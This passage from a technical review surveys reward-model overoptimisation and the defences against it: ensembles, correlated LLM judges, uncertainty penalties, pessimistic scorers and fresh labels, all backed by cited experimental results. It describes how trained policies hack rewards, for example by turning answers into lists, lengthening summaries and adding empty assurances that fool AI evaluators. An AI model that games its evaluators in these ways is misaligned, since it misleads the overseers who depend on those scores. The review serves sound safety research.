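| Good | 2 | 1.5, 2, 2, 2, 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Overrated by one model | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Overrated by all | 0 | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

If only the first two answers are available, the mean picks the worse one and the other rules pick the better one. If the third answer is also available, every rule picks the third.

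The minimum and the median also require the members' scores to be on the same scale, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure because it depends only on differences between scores. If one model scores two answers 1 and 2, and another scores them 11 and 10, the minimum always comes from the first model and the second has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because shifting one model's scores by a constant changes every answer's mean by the same amount.

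### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose each of k members makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is kσ² from the members themselves plus k(k−1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives

variance of the mean error = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/k).

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. The table shows the effect on the winner's average true quality in best-of-100, using the earlier normal model, where quality and each member's error have variance 1.

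| Correlation ρ | One member | Five members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| 0.4 | 1.77 | 2.03 | 2.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.77 | 1.85 | 1.87 |

A perfect scorer would reach 2.51. At a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited ensemble closes less than half of the gap between one member and that score, and five members provide three-quarters of the unlimited ensemble's gain.

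Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all members of an ensemble share. If every member overrates one kind of answer by 3 points, the mean overrates it by 3 points too, however many members there are. A shared bias is harmless only if it raises the scores of all answers equally, because then the ranking doesn't change. In the earlier example of a rare bad output that outscores everything else, averaging five reward models with the same flaw would select that output exactly as often as using one.

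Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means for a search. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the true quality of the top-scored of K candidates falls short of the best candidate's by at most

2√(2v log K)

on average, where v is the variance of the mean error if the errors are normal. Halving v lowers this limit by 29%, while going from 10 candidates to 10,000 doubles it. The limit is loose. In their simulations with normal errors, the actual shortfall was never more than 12% of it.

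They also show why agreement between members is weak evidence that a score is right. In an example with two panels of five, each member's error is the sum of a shared part and a private part.

| Panel | Variance of shared error | Variance of private error | Variance of the mean error | Average disagreement (variance across members) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

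Panel B's members disagree a tenth as much as panel A's, but its mean score is far less reliable. Detecting an error that all the members share requires evidence beyond their scores, such as an answer key. If all five members give an answer 6 points, its quality may be 6 with no error, or 0 with a shared error of 6.

If a stronger judge is used in place of the answer key, its own errors look like errors that the whole panel shares. Afrin and Shihab prove that two outside checks can correct for this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's, which is a hard condition for two language models to meet.

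### A favourable test with synthetic labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adapted the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues to public models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. To mimic the disagreement common among human raters, the researchers also made a version of the data with a quarter of the labels reversed. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models trained on the same data, which differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

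Coste and colleagues expected that taking the ensemble's lowest score for each answer would prevent over-optimisation as long as at least one member didn't overrate that answer. The lowest score then can't exceed the true reward, so an answer whose lowest score is high must also have a high true reward.

The experiments used best-of-N with N up to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With 44-million-parameter proxies, selecting by the ensemble's minimum score or with a variance penalty caused no over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the labels were reversed. Selecting by the mean score did cause over-optimisation with that label noise. Compared with the average result for a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

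In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to these rules eliminated it without noticeably reducing gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a weight of 0.2, and the final gold reward was substantially lower.

During training against the mean on noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold. This suggests that the policy was moving towards answers that some members overrated, which helps explain why the mean did worse. With a variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth member helped little.

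### Human labels and shared pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They combined these into ensembles of five, some with members from different pretraining runs and others with members that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

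The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out comparisons. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. When a model chose a winner, others from its pretraining run rated that winner higher than models from other runs did, so models with the same pretraining share some of their errors.

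In best-of-N on TL;DR, with the largest reward models and the mean as the combined score, the selected summary beat one from the base model at these rates:

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five members, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The best ensemble cut losses by about a third, from 14.7% to 10%. The judge in these comparisons was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. Ensembles also beat single models on TL;DR and on a dialogue task under the outside judge, which was based on PaLM 2, but varied pretraining had a clear advantage only on TL;DR.

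The rule for combining scores mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. Taking the mean usually performed best or close to it, and taking the minimum did worse overall. Cautious rules did slightly better only on TL;DR with the smaller reward models.

Reinforcement learning again exposed more problems. True reward, as measured by the larger T5 model, fell most often with single reward models. With ensembles whose members were pretrained differently, it fell only when the members were the smallest size. Judging with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking than scoring with the T5 model did, probably because the T5 model had learned some of the same errors as the reward models.

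### Hacks that every member rewards

In the dialogue data Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of answers were lists, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them. They found that after reinforcement learning against the full ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The same was true when the policy trained against each of three ensemble members separately.

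The summaries for TL;DR doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copied text, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies. On another task, which rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, leaving less that could be wrong. Ensembles brought only small gains on that task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the members rewarded the same simple strategy.

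In each case the ensemble was as vulnerable as its members. The members of an ensemble tend to disagree when familiar answers are close in quality, but they may agree confidently about answers unlike any in the training data, because they extrapolate in the same way. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards such answers.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models and that reinforcement learning could still over-optimise against an ensemble. They differ mainly in what they could detect. Coste and colleagues measured success with the gold model that had produced the labels. If that model overrated lists, a policy that wrote nothing but lists would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues had human labels, a judge from outside the training data and direct measurements of the text.

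The reversed labels probably helped the ensembles too. Random reversals don't consistently favor one kind of answer, so they are less likely to give all five members the same bias than a real human preference for longer answers is. The gains were indeed largest with noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues usually stopped after 3,000 steps.

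The amount of search can't explain the difference in best-of-N, because Coste and colleagues used far more candidates, up to 12,500 instead of 64. Their success with cautious rules is good evidence that such rules control errors that vary between training runs. Those errors may matter most in small models, which would also explain why the mean failed with 44-million-parameter reward models and did well with larger ones.

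### More members, same bias

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a limit on what averaging reward models can achieve when the policy is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. They average n reward models drawn independently from one source, such as repeated runs of the same training recipe. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be if the policy were optimised against the average of all the models the source could produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average equals the true reward, the policy approaches the best result possible at that penalty, but any bias in the average remains however many models are added.

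The guaranteed gap shrinks as 1/√n, so going from 4 members to 100 reduces it fivefold but doesn't change the result that larger ensembles converge to. The guarantee can also be very weak at first, because the constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as 5 billion for scores between −1 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1. The paper has no experiments with ensembles.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found the same limit with AI judges. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K without using the answer key. The model wrote a solution, and an evaluator read it along with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of answering yes. When the model served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the answer key.

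When they continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was "the only logical conclusion", or repeated the final answer over and over.

They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but the late collapse still happened. This is surprising because averaging log probabilities is fairly cautious. If three evaluators assign "yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 1%, averaging the logarithms gives a combined probability of 31%, while the ordinary mean is 75%. The policy evidently found wording that worked on most of the evaluators.

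Giving the evaluator some of the true answers helped far more. When the evaluator's prompt included the true answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and at 1% it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts tested this on only one dataset and with a single evaluator, but the result fits the theory, because comparing evaluators can't reveal an error they all share, while true answers can.

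### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether judges from different companies make independent errors, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their most common label.

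If k votes had independent errors, the variance of their mean error would be σ²/k. Setting the variance formula for correlated errors equal to this gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth, by the same formula that Xin applied to groups of training answers:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ).

Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes on this measure, which implies a correlation of ρ ≈ 0.39 (from 9/(1 + 8ρ) = 2.2). At that correlation, more judges add very little.

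| Judges | Effective votes at ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 2.44 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 |

The formula gives the variance of errors, not the panel's accuracy. Kohli measured accuracy directly on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In RewardBench, judges pick the better of two answers, and in the other three they decide whether one sentence follows from another.

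| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Choosing the best of nine judges on the same items used to measure its accuracy slightly inflates that accuracy, but with 1,000 items this can't explain a gap of 6.5 points. On MNLI, voting was still 4.5 points more accurate than the nine judges' average of 67.5%, so a panel is useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best.

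All nine judges also agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these errors may come from items on which people disagree, because Kohli deliberately included many of them. But the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, and only 2.0 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

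Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Among more elaborate voting methods, the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they used the correct labels to weight the votes.

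Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 judges and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the three inference tasks. They also measured how far the judges' label frequencies for each item were from those of the 100 annotators, and calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would come equally close. The panel was equivalent to 2.3 human labels on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. They estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

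Choosing judges for their differences worked better than adding more judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two of them. On all four datasets, some replacement improved both accuracy and diversity. Choosing the replacement for diversity raised their diversity measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th to 32nd. They selected the panels from thousands of alternatives and scored them on the same items, so some of the small accuracy gain is probably a winner's curse, though the larger gain in diversity is harder to explain that way.

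### When more judging lowers precision

When judges can only accept or reject, a common procedure is to ask several and accept an answer if most of them do. This pushes acceptance rates towards 0% or 100%. A majority of nine randomly chosen judges accepts an answer 90% of the time if it would convince 70% of judges, but only 10% of the time if it would convince 30%. Compared with a single judge, majority voting therefore rejects more of the wrong answers that fool a minority of judges and accepts more of those that fool most.

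Iyengar gives the exact condition under which this lowers the precision ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Let T₁ and F₁ be the rates at which one call accepts correct and wrong answers, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the rates for a majority of k calls. More judging lowers the ceiling when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones.

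Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are correct, and 95% of judges accept each correct answer. Half of the wrong answers are each accepted by 70% of judges, and the other half by 10%. One call then accepts 95% of correct answers (T₁) and 40% of wrong ones (F₁), so the ceiling is 70.4%. A majority vote of nine calls accepts almost 100% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. The ceiling falls to 68.9% because voting multiplies false acceptances by 1.13 and true ones by only 1.05.

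Iyengar tested the condition with eight AI judges, drawing one at random for each call. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, using nine calls instead of one lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems, but the average ceiling barely moved and the success rate changed by no more than 0.3 points. A third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate of 51%, only about 15% of the wrong answers would have convinced that many.

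On the science questions of GPQA, by contrast, voting over nine calls cut false acceptances by 25% and raised true ones by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of questions, and the success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. The same eight judges gained from voting on one benchmark but not the other, so developers can't decide how many calls to use just by knowing which judges they have.

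### When is an ensemble worth its cost?

Every extra judgement uses computation that could have produced another candidate. Iyengar compared policies assuming that a judge call uses as much computation as generating an answer. Always using nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best policy on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always using one call scored 0.1 and 2.6 points below it, respectively. Some repeated judging therefore helped on GPQA, but always using nine calls was worse than always using one on both benchmarks.

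When scoring takes much less compute than generation, as with a small reward model, an ensemble of about five is easier to justify. Afrin and Shihab tested five scorers on GSM8K problems, choosing among 32 answers from a very weak model. Averaging the five scores raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over a single scorer (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The evidence was clearer that averaging reduced how much the scores overstated the selected answer's quality. None of the five other rules they tried, including taking the minimum and penalizing disagreement, selected significantly better answers than the mean.

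Developers can also build an ensemble whose members share most of their parameters. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, attached three small output layers to one shared network and used the lowest of their scores. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this achieved about the same gold reward as three separate reward models, with less memory and training time. However, the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that sharing so much of the network also makes the members share more errors. The gold model came from the same OPT family as the ensemble, so the experiment may have missed some of those errors.

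Pretraining each reward model separately makes them more diverse, but few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. Fine-tuning several copies of an existing model is much cheaper, and Coste and colleagues found that its benefits added to those of a larger reward model or more data. This approach makes the most sense when the labels are noisy and the reward models are small, because much of the error then differs between training runs.

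Collecting trusted labels for a few hundred items is a good first step when using a panel of AI judges. Kohli's estimate of the number of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items. The same labels give a first indication of which judge is best, and using that judge alone may be as accurate as using all nine, at about a ninth of the cost. But the judges' errors may be more correlated on the answers a long search finds than on ordinary answers. Training against an ensemble favours outputs that all its members overrate, so some of the labelled items should be outputs that the search selects.

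## Can scores be lowered where the reward model is likely to be wrong?

A limit on how probable a search can make an output treats all rare outputs alike, whether or not the scorer has misjudged them. A more targeted approach lowers the score of each answer that the reward model has probably misjudged. The search then maximises

score − λ × estimated uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Disagreement within an ensemble is one estimate of uncertainty, but running several reward models is expensive, and researchers have found ways to do the job with one.

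The penalty helps only if uncertainty is high for answers the reward model scores too highly and low for other answers. If uncertainty were the same for every answer, the penalty would not change the ranking. The table shows four possible answers to one question, with λ = 1.

| Answer | True quality | Score | Uncertainty | Score minus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and sound | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
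| Unfamiliar and overrated | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Familiar and overrated | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Unfamiliar and excellent | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 |

The unfamiliar, overrated answer scores higher than the sound one without the penalty and lower with it. The familiar, overrated answer scores higher than the sound one either way, because its uncertainty is low and the penalty takes little off its score. No value of λ can separate the two unfamiliar answers, because they have the same score and the same uncertainty.

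Suppose each answer's score is wrong by no more than its uncertainty, and the search picks the answer with the highest penalised score, which is the score minus the uncertainty. The chosen answer's true quality is then at least its penalised score, which is at least the best answer's penalised score. That in turn is at least the best answer's true quality minus twice its uncertainty. The chosen answer can therefore be worse than the best one by at most twice the best answer's uncertainty, however much the scorer overrates the others. The guarantee is weaker when the best answer is unfamiliar to the scorer, because its uncertainty is larger.

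### Distance from the training data

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from the reward model's last layer. This layer represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The features draw on everything the model learned in pretraining, but the weights come only from the preference comparisons. The weights are therefore least reliable for combinations of features that are rare in those comparisons. The estimate is

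uncertainty = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where e is the answer's feature vector, M is the sum of eeᵀ over all the training answers plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the scale. Suppose there are only two features, and M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer with features (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b.

The preference labels don't appear in M. If annotators consistently favoured long answers over better short ones, a long answer would still count as familiar, however much the reward model overrated it.

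Zhang and colleagues first tested the uncertainty estimate with 13-billion-parameter gold models and 7-billion-parameter proxies. As PPO training widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, the estimate rose with it. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed the gap less closely, especially on the TL;DR summaries.

Their training method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), penalises the policy's answers jointly rather than separately. It finds the single set of weights, among those close enough to the fitted ones, that gives the policy's answers the lowest average score relative to some reference answers, and it trains the policy against those weights. The average penalty is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the reference answers.

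AdvPO is less cautious than penalising each answer separately. Suppose half of the policy's answers have features (0, 1), the other half have (0, −1), and the reference answers' features average to zero. Each answer has an uncertainty of b, so a per-answer penalty lowers the average score by b. But an error in the second weight that overrates one half underrates the other by the same amount. The errors cancel in the average, so AdvPO subtracts nothing.

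In the gold-model test, PPO's gold reward eventually fell, while AdvPO kept it high. Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and compared the resulting models on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 TL;DR posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of prompts won and lost. The rest were ties.

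| Comparison | Dialogue, won / lost | TL;DR, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Per-answer penalty against PPO | 33.5 / 27 | 50 / 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO against per-answer penalty | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO against penalised ensemble of three smaller models | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |

The reference answers explain much of AdvPO's success on TL;DR. When PPO used them too, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 points to 16, and with only 100 posts, a 16-point lead could be chance. On dialogue, the lead was about 11 points either way. The choice of final model also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers chose the version with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, but for AdvPO they also avoided versions whose uncertainty was still rising. Applying that rule to PPO might have improved its results,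 even without an uncertainty penalty in training.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty but measures distance from the features of the base model's outputs instead of those in the preference data.

### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

Some reinforcement learning agents explore by seeking situations where a small predictor network makes large errors, because such a network tends to predict well only what resembles its training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turn this reward for novelty into a penalty. They sampled answers to GSM8K training problems from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained a predictor, without correctness labels, to reproduce the reward model's internal features for those answers. To select among new answers, they subtract a multiple of the predictor's squared error from each answer's reward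 model score.

They scored up to 512 candidates with OASST, the weak reward model on which Huang and colleagues had tested InferenceTimePessimism. The table shows accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. BigBench-Hard is a varied set of reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
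| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score removed most of the decline, and at N = 512 it was still 1.8 points better than the reward model at its best N. On the other two benchmarks, which the predictor was not trained on, the combined score declined more, and ignoring the reward model worked better.

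Even on GSM8K, the best mixture put 80% of the weight on familiarity. It reached 81.0% at N = 512, compared with 79.8% for familiarity alone and 71.2% for the reward model alone. The choice of features mattered, since a predictor trained to match a random network never got above 74.9% at N = 512.

A predictor that reproduces the features more accurately can be worse at detecting unfamiliar answers. Larger predictors had about half the error of small ones, but final accuracy was 78% to 80% with the larger predictors and 81% to 82% with the small ones. Yu and colleagues think the larger predictors had also become good at predicting the features of unfamiliar answers.

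The penalty provably beats best-of-N in a simplified setting where the true reward and the scorer's estimate are both linear in an answer's features. The proof assumes that the scorer is exactly right about familiar features and that unfamiliar features have no effect on true quality. It therefore doesn't cover scoring errors on familiar features or answers that are good because of unfamiliar ones.

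### Training the scorer against the search

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, address the same problem in the design of proteins, superconductors and robots. A model learns from past experiments to predict how well a design will perform, and a search adjusts the design to raise the prediction. They don't estimate uncertainty. Instead, they train the model to give low values to the designs that a search finds, by minimising

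½ × mean squared error on the data + α × (mean prediction for designs found − mean prediction for designs in the data).

Training repeatedly starts from known designs, takes 50 steps in the direction that raises the current model's prediction, and lowers the prediction where those steps end. The final search also takes 50 steps, starting from the best known design, so it should stay in the region that training has corrected.

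We can see what the loss does by supposing that the model could set each design's value independently and that the search always found the same designs. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

prediction = average measured value − α(w − 1),

where w is how common a design is among those found, divided by how common it is in the data. At α = 0.5, a design three times as common among those found loses one point. The average reduction over the designs found is 2α times the chi-squared divergence defined earlier. A real network can't set values independently, so lowering one prediction also lowers those for similar designs.

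Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the average prediction for the designs found is no higher than their average true value, though individual designs can still be overrated. The proof assumes smooth functions and an idealised network.

The experiments covered seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and only the best counted. The conservative model had a normalised average score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for searching against the mean of an ensemble, 0.829 for searching against its minimum, and 0.750 for searching against one ordinary model. The danger was greatest with complex designs. On a task to design a four-legged robot's body, the best design in the data already scored 0.565, but searching against the ordinary model led to a score of 0.293, and searching against the ensembles led to scores below 0.48. For DNA sequences only eight letters long, the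 conservative model brought no benefit, scoring 0.945 compared with 0.977 for the ordinary one.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language. They fine-tuned a reward model to score best-of-64 winners low relative to the base model's usual summaries, while still fitting the human comparisons. They then used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, and an AI judge compared its summaries with human-written ones.

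| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Training with the pessimistic reward model didn't need a KL penalty, but the result was only 0.6 points better than ordinary training with the penalty. In best-of-N selection with N = 16, the pessimistic model raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2%. This gain probably came from better ranking rather than from preventing over-optimisation, because the ordinary reward model's win rate was still higher at N = 128 than at N = 16.

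### Errors that look familiar

*RewardUQ* (2026) measures how often uncertainty estimates miss an error. It gives each answer a range of plausible scores and counts a prediction as "confident false" if the worse answer's whole range lies above the better answer's. It compares four estimators, including one that uses a single model and nearly the same formula as the feature distance above. No estimator was best in every setting, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Larger models brought diminishing returns on a measure that penalises confident errors, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

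*RewardUQ* tested the estimators only on fixed sets of comparisons, so it doesn't show how well they work under search, which selects for confident errors. The gold-model test by Zhang and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because the label errors they added were random. Their human preference data may contain systematic biases, but win rates don't show whether the penalty stopped the policy from exploiting them.

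Training the scorer against the search could in principle do better, because it lowers the scores of whatever outputs the search finds, whether or not they resemble the scorer's training data. But the human labels limit how much it can lower them. If annotators preferred lists, lowering the scores of lists would make the scorer fit their comparisons worse. Neither Trabucco and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested this kind of bias.

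### Good answers unlike the data

A cautious search can still improve on the data. Using the conservative model of Trabucco and colleagues, the search found a better design than the best known one on all seven tasks, though always within 50 steps of that design. They warn that too large an α would keep the search from leaving the data.

The unpenalised policy of Xu and colleagues had a KL divergence of 114 nats from the base model and still wrote good summaries. A tight KL limit would have excluded this policy. The large divergence doesn't show that the summaries were original, because a new habit such as a stock greeting can also produce one.

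Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show that pessimism can leave good options undervalued. Pessimism lowers scores, so it can't correct one that is already too low. Because preference labels are partly random, an answer with few comparisons may look better or worse than it is. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that their pessimistic training method finds the best policy in an example where a bad answer looks good by luck. In an example where a good answer looks bad, the method loses more than 0.2 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, even though the initial model was already the best possible.

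Their remedy reduces the influence of rare comparisons, so that the model keeps its original preferences where data are scarce. Adding it raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow general instructions, by 2.0 to 3.6 points in four settings. The remedy protects good answers only if the initial model already favours them.

### Does the penalty reward blandness?

A strong enough penalty makes the search return the most ordinary answer it can find, which may be enough on mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues asked for the final number after a particular marker, but many answers that the reward model scored highly omitted the marker. The penalty moved one wrong answer without the marker from first to 996th of 1,000, and on another problem it moved a correct, properly formatted answer from 976th to first.

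Yu and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity alone filters out badly formatted answers. They compared familiarity with the reward model and with the combined score, but not with discarding answers that lacked the marker, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from detecting problems subtler than bad formatting.

Favoring familiar responses could do more harm in fiction or research, where the best work is often unusual. None of these studies tested a task that rewards originality. Such a test should include selection by familiarity alone, as Yu and colleagues did, to show whether adding the reward model's score improves the results.

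## Can a verifier be improved faster than it is exploited?

Penalties and cautious selection rules limit the damage from a scorer's errors without correcting them. Developers can also correct the scorer, but this changes which outputs the search selects, and the new ones may score well because of errors that nobody had noticed. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes how this happens in training. Each round moves the policy towards outputs that the verifier misjudges, so a one-time correction stops holding after the next round.

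### Fresh labels

The most direct correction is to collect judgements on the outputs the search now produces, retrain the reward model and search again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, in which true reward is d(α − β log d) and d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so k rounds give

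true reward = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Relabelling therefore adds βd log k to the true reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, as in the earlier example, a single round peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72. Covering that distance in two rounds gives 2.30, and four rounds give 3.24.

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. In this example, if true rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, even a perfect scorer can't gain more than √2 × d, or 3.84, over this distance. The formula gives a larger gain than that at seven rounds, so the estimate has failed by then.

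Relabelling also leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't change the part of the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute to ordinary noise. In the normal model with equal variances, half of the winning score is error, so a new reward model with equally noisy scores will overrate its own winners by just as much.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of relabelling. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters on these labels, then used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxies. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank over the rounds. Beyond about 200 nats, gold reward fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. But the gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation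 remained after the fourth in every setting they tried.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. But by the fourth round the pool was four times as large, and more labels help even if they aren't fresh. Reward models trained only on the newest batch also did much better than the first round's model, which is stronger evidence that fresh labels help.

The best policies restarted from the base model in every round, but Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes that each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues tried continuing, the policy over-optimised in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better scorer may therefore fail to repair a policy that trained against a worse one.

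Developers can also repair a hand-written reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learned a correction from comparisons between the current agent's behaviour and that of a safe reference policy. Where the original function ranked a pair wrongly, their method favoured lowering the worse behaviour's reward over raising the better one's. Repairing the function this way took far fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch. But the comparisons reveal only the errors that agents exploit during the repair, so a longer search afterwards might find others.

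### Searching for exploits on purpose

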